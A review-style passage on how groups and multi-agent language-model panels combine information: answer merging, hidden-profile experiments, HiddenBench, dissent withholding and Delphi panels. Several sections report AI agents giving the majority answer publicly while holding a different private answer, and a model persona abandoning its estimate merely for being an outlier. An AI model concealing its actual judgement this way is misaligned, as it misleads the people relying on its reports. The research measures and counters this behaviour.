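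On about 1% of problems, the merged answer was right although all eight drafts were wrong. In one case Jayalath and colleagues describe, the drafts contained different arithmetic errors and the merged solution kept the correct steps from each. They don't count wrong answers that appeared in no draft, but their figures set an upper limit. The vote always picks an answer from one of the drafts, so a new answer must differ from the vote. The merged answer was wrong and differed from the vote on 0.7% of problems for Qwen and 1.4% for Gemma, so new wrong answers were at most that common. Some of those errors probably came from choosing a draft whose wrong answer had lost the vote.

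On these maths problems, merging seems to have created new right answers about as often as new wrong ones, or more often. It may work less well on other kinds of problems, because a model can recheck a sum more easily than a disputed diagnosis.

Merging solutions doesn't always beat a majority vote. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-1.7B merge eight of its own solutions to each problem from four maths competitions. They compared the results with a majority vote and with a copy of the model trained to merge solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems each method solved.

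| Competition | Majority vote | Merging, untrained | Merging, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 67.9 | 63.6 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| HMMT 2024 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 33.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 |

The untrained model scored about four points below the vote on AIME 2024 and within about a point of it on the other competitions. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the small differences mean little. The AIME 2024 result shows that a weak model can get problems wrong that a vote would have got right, but it doesn't show why. The model may have combined steps into an answer that no draft contained, or it may have followed a wrong draft.

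Training raised the score on all four competitions, which suggests that models can learn to merge answers. Training worked best when the majority was already right on a moderate share of the training problems. A model trained only on problems where the majority was wrong did worse than majority voting on AIME 2024 and HMMT 2024.

### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The three agents in the drug example all said no before they combined their premises, but each had a reason that the other two rejected. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin described a related situation, which he called spurious unanimity, where people all prefer the same option only because their differences in belief and in values cancel out.

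Suppose two villagers both support a new road. One wants more visitors and expects the road to bring them, while the other wants fewer and expects it to keep them away. If they learned the road's real effect, one of them would change sides. Mongin argued that such unanimity gives a group much less reason to act than it appears to. Something similar can happen when agents with the same values answer a factual question, because two mistaken beliefs can also cancel out, as they did for agents 2 and 3.

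Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, looked for agreement of this kind in medical debates. They illustrate it with three agents who all recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give three incompatible accounts of how the drug works. In their experiments, three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered about 500 questions from each of two medical tests, MedQA and MedThink-Bench, and then debated for one round. A program split the reasoning of the agents who had given the majority answer into steps, matched similar steps and flagged contradictions.

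After the debate, contradictions between matched steps fell from 10.4% to 3.5% on MedQA and from 14.4% to 5.4% on MedThink-Bench. But the similarity of the agents' reasoning fell slightly, from 0.801 to 0.787 on MedQA and from 0.801 to 0.769 on MedThink-Bench, on a scale where 1 means identical. Wang and Yang call this combination the consistency illusion, because the agents appear to agree more while their arguments become less alike. Debate left accuracy almost unchanged.

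The evidence for the illusion is mixed. After debate, about 15% of questions had no two agents with the same answer, so the researchers couldn't score them. When they counted these as complete contradictions, debate had more contradictions than independent voting, not fewer. They report that overall alignment still drops under this test, but the test gives unscored questions a very low alignment score, which makes a drop almost inevitable. On MedQA, the difference in overall alignment between debate and independent voting was too small to distinguish from zero. It was clearer on MedThink-Bench, and larger still in a repeat with Llama 3.3 70B on 100 questions.

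Different reasoning behind a shared answer isn't always a bad sign. For each test, Wang and Yang examined the 50 right answers whose supporting arguments matched least after debate. On MedQA, the arguments were different but compatible in 23 cases and had contradictory premises in only two. Two compatible arguments for one answer can be better evidence than the same argument twice. Eleven cases were more worrying because an agent had adopted the majority's answer without giving any reasoning.

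Wang and Yang then changed the prompt so that agents had to state each claim separately, name a medical fact that supports it, and agree or disagree with specific claims by their peers. The agents' reasoning became more similar, and every agent in the 50 worst-matched cases on each test now gave some reasoning. The number of those cases with contradictory premises rose from two to 12 on MedQA and from one to 15 on MedThink-Bench, probably because vague wording no longer hid the contradictions. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points on both tests with Qwen and by 6.0 points with Llama, though none of these drops was statistically significant. The new prompt therefore makes it easier to see when agents agree for incompatible reasons, but there is no sign that it helps them agree on the right answer.

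## Hidden profiles: when the right answer is the one nobody starts with

In the drug example, three agents began with the right answer and lost it by combining their judgements. In a hidden profile, by contrast, every member of the group begins with a wrong answer, although their combined knowledge points to the right one. Psychologists use hidden profiles to test whether groups combine what their members know.

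*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives a simple example in which three people choose between A and B. Of eleven equally convincing facts, seven favor A (a1 to a7) and four favor B (b1 to b4).

| | Facts for A | Facts for B | First choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Member 1 | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Member 2 | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
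| Member 3 | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | A |

Each member knows three facts for A and four for B, so B is the sensible first choice for all of them. They have to exchange facts to see that there are seven for A and only four for B. Nobody has reasoned badly, and no minority starts with the right answer for the others to listen to.

If the group chooses A, it chooses an answer that no member held at the start. A rule that restricts the group to its round 0 answers would block this outcome, the only good one, even if the rule protects other groups from new wrong answers. A rule that ends the debate as soon as the agents agree would also block it, because these members agree before they have said anything.

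### An election with split information

Stasser and Titus tested this with students, who read about three invented candidates for student body president and then met in groups of four to choose one. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. A was "best" only in having more points that other students had rated as good.

When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In the other 38 groups, each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four bad ones, and the descriptions made B, or both B and C, look better than they should have. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though their members together had all of A's good points and had been warned that their information might differ.

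Discussion didn't correct members' first impressions. In the groups where the split favoured B alone, 61% of members preferred B beforehand and 75% did afterwards. Members of the groups with split information also remembered more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before, although most had read those points at the start. They remembered no more of its bad points, most of which they could have learned from one another.

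The 18% is only seven groups, and each had at least two members who preferred A from the start. The split didn't work perfectly, so between a fifth and a quarter of students still favoured A at the start. Across all conditions, only one of the 56 groups that reached a decision chose a candidate whom none of its members had initially favoured.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups discussed far more shared than unshared information, and they were about eight times less likely to find the solution than groups whose members all had the full information.

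### Why the decisive facts don't come up

One cause is that more people can mention a shared fact. Suppose each member of a three-person group has an independent 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, while a fact that only one of them knows comes up 40% of the time.

In the table, the other members hold four facts for A, and a member must hear at least two of them before A looks better than B. If each fact has a 40% chance of being mentioned, this happens 52% of the time. But people also tend to mention facts that support their own preference. If these members, who all prefer B, are half as likely to mention a fact for A, the chance of hearing at least two falls to 18%. These percentages are invented, but the calculation assumes nothing about human psychology except this tendency to mention supporting facts, so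 it could apply to AI agents too.

Groups may also bargain over preferences instead of discussing facts, as Daniel Gigone and Reid Hastie described in 1993. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) reported an extreme case in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Members of one group told one another which candidate they preferred, found that they agreed, and stopped without mentioning any facts. Across all the groups in the study, members mentioned 79% of the shared facts and 55% of the unshared ones, and repeated the shared ones more often.

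Groups may also favor shared facts for social reasons. Other members can confirm a shared fact, which makes it easier to trust, and people seem to think better of a colleague who mentions things they already know. Someone with low status therefore takes a risk by bringing up a fact nobody else has heard.

Even a group that shares all its information can miss the right answer. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2003 that, even without group pressure, people judge new facts in light of their first preference, so someone who prefers B may give too little weight to a fact that favors A. A later experiment, *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, tested a remedy for individuals. People who listed and structured all the information about each option were more likely to identify the best and worst ones.

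### Dissent helps even when every dissenter is wrong

Groups did no better when their information divided them between B and C. Only 12% of these groups chose A, compared with 24% of groups whose information favoured B alone, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help, because a divided group would have to argue about the facts.

Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) got a more encouraging result in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*. Half of the three-person groups whose members each preferred a different candidate found the best one, while groups that began unanimous never did. But there were only three candidates, so each of those divided groups had a member who already preferred the best one. The benefit could have come from that member rather than from the disagreement.

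Schulz-Hardt and colleagues separated the two explanations by adding a fourth candidate. Students chose a pilot for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, but four good and two bad for each of the others. The researchers then formed groups of three according to the students' first choices.

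| Members' first choices | Number of groups | Groups that chose the best applicant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same wrong applicant | 28 | 7% |
| Different applicants, all wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Different applicants, one of them right | 42 | 62% |
| Any, with full information for everyone | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement improved the decision even when no member initially favoured the best applicant, although the difference between 7% and 26% was barely statistically significant. Starting with three favourites rather than two made no difference. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for unanimous ones, and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. They also talked more about the best applicant, which accounted for the better decisions. A member who already favoured that applicant helped more directly, by arguing for them.

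In the first two rows, nobody began with the right answer, yet 14 of the 74 groups (19%) reached it. A rule against new answers would have prevented all 14 of these correct decisions, out of 40 made by groups with split information. The other 26 came from groups in which one member was right at the start, so the rule would not have affected them.

### Groups that solve a puzzle no member had solved

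Groups can also reach a new right answer when all members see the same facts. The best-known examples use the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle with four cards that each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Only the vowel and the odd number could break the rule, so participants need to turn over both, but most people miss the odd number.

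In 1998, David Moshman and Molly Geil reported that 9% of students working alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six students. Some of the successful groups had no member who had solved the puzzle beforehand. Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos later published 500 group text chats about the puzzle. In 43.8% of the groups that finished with the right answer, no member had started with it.

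The members had no private facts to exchange, so they must have reached the right answer by reasoning. One person might explain why turning over the even number wouldn't help, and another might notice what an odd number could have on its back. Once somebody explains the answer, it is easy to check. Arguments that one applicant would make a better pilot than another are much less conclusive, which may be why groups find new right answers more often on this puzzle than in the personnel experiments.

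### HiddenBench: hidden profiles for AI agents

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built a collection of 65 hidden profiles called HiddenBench. In one, four village leaders must decide where to evacuate. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one thing the others don't:

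- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A huge fire has blocked the supply truck.

The first two facts rule out the bridge and the last two rule out the tunnel, leaving the road to North Hill. None of them means much alone. An agent that knows the river's height has no particular reason to mention it unless it hears about the dam.

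Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from experiments on people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the rest. Of the 200 tasks it generated, they kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. By design, then, a single agent with all the facts can usually solve the tasks, but agents rarely can before they talk.

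They then tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families. On average, 30.1% of agents chose the right option after discussion, compared with 80.7% of single agents given all the facts. The best groups were copies of Gemini-2.5-Pro, which reached 67.1% but fell 31 points short of the model's score alone with full information. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fell 75 points short, and copies of GPT-5-Nano did not improve after discussion. Models that did well alone did not reliably do well in groups.

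Human groups had trouble too. Li and colleagues gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people, who chatted online for 15 minutes and earned money for a right answer.

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Right with all facts from the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. With only three tasks and 24 groups, this is weak evidence that people are better at sharing facts, but it shows that the tasks aren't trivial for people.

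The instructions probably lowered the agents' scores. Li and colleagues told them to keep each message to one or two sentences and didn't tell them that others had different facts, whereas the students in both personnel experiments knew that their facts might differ. On the same three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that others had different facts raised their score to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. More rounds didn't clearly help. The score was 23.3% after 15 rounds and 13.3% after 20, but the margins of error were large.

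Larger groups did worse. After discussion, GPT-4.1 agents were right 51.4% of the time in groups of three, 32.1% in groups of four and 2.3% in groups of seven. Li and colleagues read this as a warning about adding agents, but the tasks also get harder, because each extra agent brings another fact the group needs. If every private fact had an 80% chance of coming up, all three would come up 51% of the time, and all seven only 21%. The results for groups of five or more also come from only five tasks per group size.

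Li and colleagues also tried to create dissent by telling some agents to be adversarial. On the three tasks, one such agent in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, human groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, though with more personal conflict. But the dissenters in the airline experiment actually preferred another applicant and had reasons to give. An agent that has to oppose whatever it hears may attack a right answer as readily as a wrong one.

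### Asking for facts before answers

HiddenBench shows most clearly that agents can use the private facts once they hear them. When a program added each agent's full information to its first message, 92.6% of GPT-4.1 agents and 98.2% of Gemini-2.5-Flash agents chose correctly on a sample of 18 tasks. A secretary who summarised the discussion after each round could record only facts that agents had mentioned, and appointing one helped less, especially with GPT-4.1 (24.1%, compared with 71.3% for Gemini).

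Real agents may have too much information to paste into a message, so Li and colleagues also tested a short protocol. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes. On the same 18 tasks, the protocol raised GPT-4.1 from 3.7% to 80.0%, Gemini-2.5-Flash from 17.3% to 72.7%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite from 4.3% to 74.3%.

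The true improvement is probably smaller, because those starting figures are oddly low. On the full benchmark, ordinary discussion scored 55.0% with Gemini-2.5-Flash, 39.4% with Flash-Lite, and 32.1% with GPT-4.1 in groups of four. Fifteen of the 18 tasks were a random sample, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The protocol still beats these higher figures for all three models, but by 18 to 48 points instead of 55 to 76. It may also suit these tasks unusually well, because in most of them each agent has only one private fact to include.

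*Consilience*, a system described by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), directs the conversation turn by turn. Before each turn, every agent reports how likely it finds each option. A controller then asks for one of four things: a challenge to the leading answer, an explanation of a disagreement, a fact that no agent has shared, or a contribution from an agent that has said little. It sends the first two requests to the agent that disagrees most and the other two to the agent that has spoken least.

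Across 12 models, the best version of *Consilience* got 83% of HiddenBench tasks right, compared with 26% for agents that only took turns. That version used fixed rules and did slightly better than one with a trained controller and two in which a language model made the choices. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model and the strongest in the comparison, solved 43.1% of the tasks when they only took turns and 100% when a program managed their discussion.

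On average, the fixed-rule version beat even single agents that had all the facts by 13 points. About two thirds of that advantage comes from three small Qwen models, which may handle the facts better when given a few at a time. The advantage was under five points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The size of these gains is uncertain. *Consilience*'s scores are all multiples of 1/45, but HiddenBench has 65 tasks, so Babu and colleagues probably compared their method's results on a subset with ordinary discussion on the full set. The method also requires a lot of computation because it simulates the effect of every possible request before making one. The paper proves a statistical guarantee for these choices, but the guarantee applies to the controller's own measure of progress, not to the final answer.

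When Babu and colleagues removed the requests one at a time, accuracy fell most without the request that brings in quiet agents, and second most without the request for new facts. Removing the challenge to the leading answer had less effect. This suggests that, on hidden profiles, criticism helps mainly when it brings out information.

Han (2026), in *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?*, found much the same with a logic puzzle that had 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. Four instances of Llama-3.1-8B each copied four different cards into a common table, and a final call that answered from the table was always right. With three agents and two cards each, the group was right 26% of the time. The complete system beat the much larger Llama-3.3-70B by 58 points when the larger model made the same number of calls without a common table, so it never saw all the clues together.

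### When agents keep their disagreement to themselves

Agents can withhold disagreement as well as facts. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine models for a public answer in each round and, in a separate query, for a private answer that no other agent would see. They counted an agent as withholding dissent if its previous private answer differed from the majority answer it saw, but it then gave the majority answer publicly.

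They also worked out how much withholding a group can afford. Suppose nearly every agent is wrong and a few are right. Let c be the chance that a right agent hides its disagreement, and a the chance that an agent who does so also comes to give the majority's answer in private. Let γ be the net rate at which visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer. In each round, the share of right agents is then multiplied by

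1 − c × a + (1 − c) × γ

The first product is the loss from agents who hide their view and then give it up. The second is the gain from those who speak. The right minority grows only if the gain is larger, which means that c must be below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the minority can still win when agents hide 54% of their disagreements, but not when they hide 55%. If a rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

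The further a group's withholding rate was above its limit, the less discussion helped. This pattern appeared on Mansuri and colleagues' own hidden profiles, on HiddenBench, and on a set of medical cases, but was unclear on a fourth test, which used multi-step questions. Agents withheld less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion.

The researchers then controlled withholding directly in four models to test whether it caused the difference. Making agents always go along with the majority removed nearly all the benefit of discussion, but making them always state their private answer helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answer in public and in private, so they had little hidden disagreement to reveal.

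Models that reason before answering withheld less dissent than GPT-4o-mini, but they more readily changed their private answers to match the majority's, and they tended to share facts that supported their own choice. They made better use of decisive evidence when an agent shared it, but this happened less often. Turning reasoning off lowered *a* and increased the benefit of discussion. GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, gained more from discussion than the reasoning models did.

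The equation can't describe a pure hidden profile, though. If no agent is right at the start, the share of right agents is zero, and multiplying it leaves it at zero. Mansuri and colleagues note that their model underestimates how often groups recover from a wrong majority, and that these recoveries occur when agents add private clues to the shared evidence. A group with no right member has to exchange facts or find a new argument, whereas a right minority can prevail by speaking up.

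### Debates in which all agents see the same facts

In an ordinary cooperative debate, every agent receives the same question and background, so the group can't miss a decisive fact because one agent failed to share it. That is the main failure in HiddenBench, and it can't explain why ordinary debates lose right answers. Something closer to a hidden profile can still arise if the agents are different models that learned different things, or if each searches for its own sources.

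Copies of one model differ only by chance. One copy might remember a theorem or notice an exception that the others miss. Suppose each copy has an 80% chance of thinking of an obvious argument for B and a 10% chance of noticing the exception that makes A right. In a group of three, an average of 2.4 agents will bring up the argument for B, but the chance that at least one notices the exception is only 27%. The obvious argument then behaves like a shared fact and the exception like a private one, except that any copy could find the exception by thinking longer or trying again.

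*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) directly compares people and agents who all see the same facts. Shao took 100 of the human groups that had discussed the Wason puzzle and replaced each person with a DeepSeek-V4-Flash agent that started from the answer the person had given before the discussion. Among the 45 groups where every person had written at least one message, 51.1% of the human discussions ended in unanimous agreement. The agents replaying them ended in unanimous agreement 85.2% of the time in the model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

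So agents that start with the same disagreements as people resolve them more often than people do, which may leave less time for dissent to bring out new arguments. Shao also ran a version in which the agents never saw one another's messages. This version serves as a control for reflection, and the table compares it with a discussion of the same length.

| | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
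| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat mode, peers hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat mode, peers visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning mode, peers hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning mode, peers visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, seeing peers roughly doubled the rate of consensus on the right answer and made consensus on a wrong answer nearly seven times as common. In reasoning mode, it increased only consensus on wrong answers.

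In reasoning mode, many groups reached the right answer even though no member had started with it. Only 11% of agents in this mode began with the right cards, so with about four agents per group, at most 44% of groups can have had a member who started with the right answer. In the main run, 84% of groups ended unanimous on the right answer, so at least 40% of all groups must have reached it without such a member. But the control shows that the model could already solve the puzzle alone, and that the answers Shao assigned in round 0 had hidden this ability. The result therefore differs from the collective discovery that people make on the same puzzle.

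When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents did much worse. They still reached unanimity in 98.7% of groups, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao doesn't report how many of those wrong answers were new to the group, and didn't run this puzzle with peers hidden. The agents may have misled one another, or each may have misread the reworded rule in the same way.

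## Delphi procedures: what anonymous rounds prevent and what they do not

Shao's agents read one another's messages and usually ended up agreeing unanimously, often on a wrong answer. Human committees can do the same, and in the early 1950s researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, devised a procedure called Delphi to prevent it. Each expert fills in a questionnaire without meeting the others, receives a summary of everyone's answers, and then fills in the questionnaire again. After a few rounds, the organisers take the median or mean as the group's answer.

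*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions output by a given amount. Nobody could look that number up, and Delphi is meant for questions like this, where experts know something relevant but not the answer.

### What each part is for

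Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three things that go wrong in meetings and matches a part of the procedure to each.

Anonymity guards against dominant people. Whoever talks most tends to sway a meeting, and Dalkey notes very little correlation between how much people talk and how much they know. Anonymity also makes it easier to back down, because nobody else can tell who has changed an estimate.

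Controlled feedback is meant to cut out what Dalkey calls noise, the large part of any meeting that concerns members' own interests rather than the problem. Between rounds, each expert sees only a summary of the answers, typically the median and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half. Iteration then lets the experts use that summary to reconsider their answers.

Delphi uses a statistical group answer to reduce pressure to conform, which Dalkey illustrates with Asch's experiments. A committee that needs a unanimous report has to persuade its last dissenter, but a Delphi panel doesn't need a consensus. Its members can finish far apart and every estimate still counts towards the result, although that result can be wrong.

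None of these parts reveals a fact that only one member knows, so they don't solve the hidden profile problem. Members who see the group's median learn no facts about the question from it.

### Delphi against meetings and simple averages

Dalkey's team at RAND collected about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, mostly from students at the University of California. The team took the questions from almanacs and asked, for example, how many telephones Africa had in 1965. In one experiment, two groups of five answered some questions by discussion and others by Delphi. Delphi came closer to the correct answer on 13 questions and discussion on seven, a split that chance could easily produce.

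In a second experiment, 23 people gave estimates, saw the group's median and quartiles, and revised. The median improved on eight of 20 questions and got worse on four. They then discussed the questions in groups of three, with one pair, and revised again. This time the median improved on nine questions and got worse on eight. Discussion changed the median on more questions than the feedback had, with almost no net benefit.

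Across the larger set of experiments, a second round improved the median on 89 questions, worsened it on 51 and left it unchanged on 80. This is a modest gain, and when the first median was already close to the truth, the second was on average slightly further away.

In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi beat ordinary discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Against statistical groups, whose estimates are simply averaged, it won 12, lost two and tied two. The second comparison is more telling because averaging amounts to stopping a Delphi after its first round, so the later rounds must usually have helped. These counts don't show by how much, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods. They also caution that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from the original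 in important ways.

Later evidence is less favourable to Delphi. In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe had 227 people answer ten factual questions, with 11 groups using each method. The four methods didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy. Delphi matched meetings on eight questions and beat them on two.

Sackman (1974), a harsher critic of Delphi, called the conventional procedure "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" in *Delphi Assessment* and wanted to replace it with properly designed questionnaires. Much of the evidence that Rowe and Wright counted came later, but one worry behind such criticism, that the procedure itself may produce the experts' agreement, has held up well.

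### Why later rounds can help

If everyone simply moved closer to the median, the median would stay where it was, so this movement alone can't explain why it improves. Dalkey explains the improvement by dividing the panel into holdouts, who keep their first estimate, and swingers, who change it. If the holdouts are more accurate, the group's average improves as the swingers move.

Let h be the holdouts' share of the panel, H their average estimate and S the swingers' average. Suppose the swingers move a fraction c of the way towards the group's average. Then the group's average changes by

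h × (1 − h) × c × (H − S)

which is always a move towards the holdouts. It brings the group closer to the truth whenever the holdouts were closer to the truth than the whole group was.

For example, if three holdouts say 110 and two swingers say 60, the average is 90. If the swingers then move halfway to the average, to 75, the new average is 96. If the true value is 100, this shift reduces the error from 10 to 4. If the true value is 65, the same shift increases the error from 25 to 31, because the swingers were nearly right at the start.

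In Dalkey's data, the holdouts were usually more accurate than the swingers. An estimate's distance from the group's median best predicted whether people changed it. Distance from the truth also mattered, but much less. The holdouts were therefore more accurate mainly because most of them had started near the median, which was usually fairly good, and less because accurate people knew they were accurate.

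The theory behind Delphi fails when most of a panel shares a mistake. The median is then wrong, the people near it see no reason to revise their answers, and the one member who is right is an outlier under pressure to change. Delphi makes the group's answer worse in this case by the same process that normally improves it.

In the RAND data, the number of questions on which the whole group was more accurate than its holdouts rose from 94 in the first round to 125 in the second. Convergence alone doesn't explain this increase, because an average that only moves towards the holdouts can't become more accurate than they are. Dalkey took the increase as a sign that people brought in some knowledge they hadn't used the first time.

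Rowe and Wright went on to study who changes an estimate and why. In an experiment they published in 1996, the panellists who were most accurate at first changed least, as the theory requires. But in 2005, with Andrew McColl, they found that majorities strongly influenced minorities even when the majority was wrong. In their later review, *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, they conclude that a change of opinion is most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and protects its minority. Anonymity keeps a minority from being shouted down, but its members can still see that they are outnumbered.

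### Panels that follow a false median

The clearest way to distinguish learning from conformity is to give panelists a false report of the group's answers. If their estimates move toward a made-up median, the convergence can't come from knowledge they shared with one another.

In a Delphi study around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant asked people in Virginia to rate possible goals for a school of education. They falsely told the panel that a goal it had rated below average had scored highly. In the next round, the panel rated that goal well above average.

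Ratings of goals have no right answer, so moving towards false feedback on them could be harmless open-mindedness. Nelson's *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements* used questions of fact instead. Two groups of 30 US Air Force officers each judged 30 statements. Each group received false statistics on a different half of the statements, so each served as a control for the other. Again, estimates moved towards the false figures. The officers who received them also became less confident, however confident they had been at the start.

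Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from false group feedback. Tolon (2005), in *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, had people with a background in mathematics estimate the areas of irregular shapes, a task well within their abilities. Most still tended to move towards a false group answer.

These participants, like agents that follow their peers, may have acted reasonably on the evidence they had. But a false figure may be one that no member gave, so a panel can converge on a new wrong answer that no one argued for.

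The usual Delphi rules also put some pressure on outliers to change their answers. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version in which respondents whose answers fall outside the middle half are invited to defend or re-evaluate them. Someone near the median can repeat an estimate without comment, while an outlier has to write a justification or move, and a tired expert may well prefer to move.

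In Dalkey's data, first-round panels that agreed more closely tended to have smaller errors. Panels agreed more in the second round, but their error at any given level of agreement was larger than in the first. Dalkey concluded that there had been too much convergence.

### When the middle is nobody's answer

An accurately reported median can also mislead a panel. Suppose six engineers estimate how many years a bridge has left. Three think corrosion has reached the main cables and say 5, 6 and 7. Three think it hasn't and say 40, 42 and 45. The median is 23.5 years, halfway between 7 and 40, and the mean is about 24. No engineer gave either figure, and none would defend one, because the bridge will last either a few years or several decades, depending on the state of the cables.

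Now the organisers report a median of 23.5, and in each round every engineer moves halfway towards it:

| | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | 5.0 | 23.5 | 45.0 | 40 |
| Round 2 | 14.3 | 23.5 | 34.3 | 20 |
| Round 3 | 18.9 | 23.5 | 28.9 | 10 |
| Round 4 | 21.2 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 5 |

By round 4 the panel looks close to agreement on 24 years, which is wrong whichever account of the cables is true. If the two accounts are equally likely, 24 years is a fair average for an accountant responsible for hundreds of such bridges, but it doesn't help decide when to replace this one.

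With an odd number of members, the first median is always some member's own estimate, but the mean usually isn't. Better feedback would also help. If the engineers saw the quartiles, which are 6 and 42 here, they could at least tell that the panel is split, and a chart of all six estimates would make the split obvious. Dalkey noticed that people moved to the nearest quartile more often than a simple drift towards the median would predict, so some of these engineers might stay close to the estimates on their own side of the split.

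### Scalable Delphi

Language models make a Delphi panel cheap to run. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of a model different expert personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Another copy, the mediator, summarised their estimates and reasons without saying whose they were, and the panel then revised its estimates once. Each panel ran on either GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1.

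Their most striking result is that panel estimates of how well AI agents do on hacking tests correlate at 0.91 to 0.98 with the agents' real scores. But this correlation comes from averaging a single round, so it supports asking a model five times and averaging the answers, and is not evidence for Delphi.

The feedback rounds appear in the repetitions of studies with human experts. One of these studies concerned ransomware, and its worksheet listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average amount they pay ($550,000). The question was how large the average ransom would be if attackers had help from AI. Four of the five Opus personas multiplied the two figures to get a starting point of $165,000, then estimated between $170,000 and $180,000 for the least capable AI. The fifth started from $550,000, as the human experts had, and estimated $575,000.

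The mediator reported a minimum of $170,000, a mean of $254,000 and a maximum of $575,000, and added that one expert was notably higher. The fifth persona then cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000. It explained that it had been "an outlier on the high side" and should moderate. No panellist had given an estimate near $275,000, and that figure fits neither reading of the question. If the other four had kept their estimates, the panel's mean would have fallen from $254,000 to $194,000.

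Lorenz and Fritz call the higher reading the correct one, which is debatable because the question, read literally, was about the average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays. But the persona kept its own reading and only lowered its estimate, much like an engineer moving halfway to 23.5 years.

The GPT-5.1 panel split the same way, four to one, but its outlier kept its position and suggested that the others were confusing the size of the ransom with the chance of payment. The dissent therefore stayed visible in the panel's spread, but the median remained low.

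More generally, feedback brought the personas within each panel closer together but barely narrowed the gap between panels. On the ransomware questions, personas on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 in the second. The same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 in the second. Feedback had no way to close this gap, because each panel ran on one model and received none of the other's estimates. Someone who ran only one panel would see the final half-point disagreement but miss the 4.4-point difference between models. Lorenz and Fritz sensibly recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the difference between models, rather than by agreement within the final panel.

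They also say that the panels' spread dropped about as much as the human experts' did, but their own figures show a drop of 61% for Opus, 25% for the experts and 20% for GPT-5.1, which had little spread to lose. Opus therefore seems to have been much more compliant than the experts it stood in for.

### Setting confidence in safety cases

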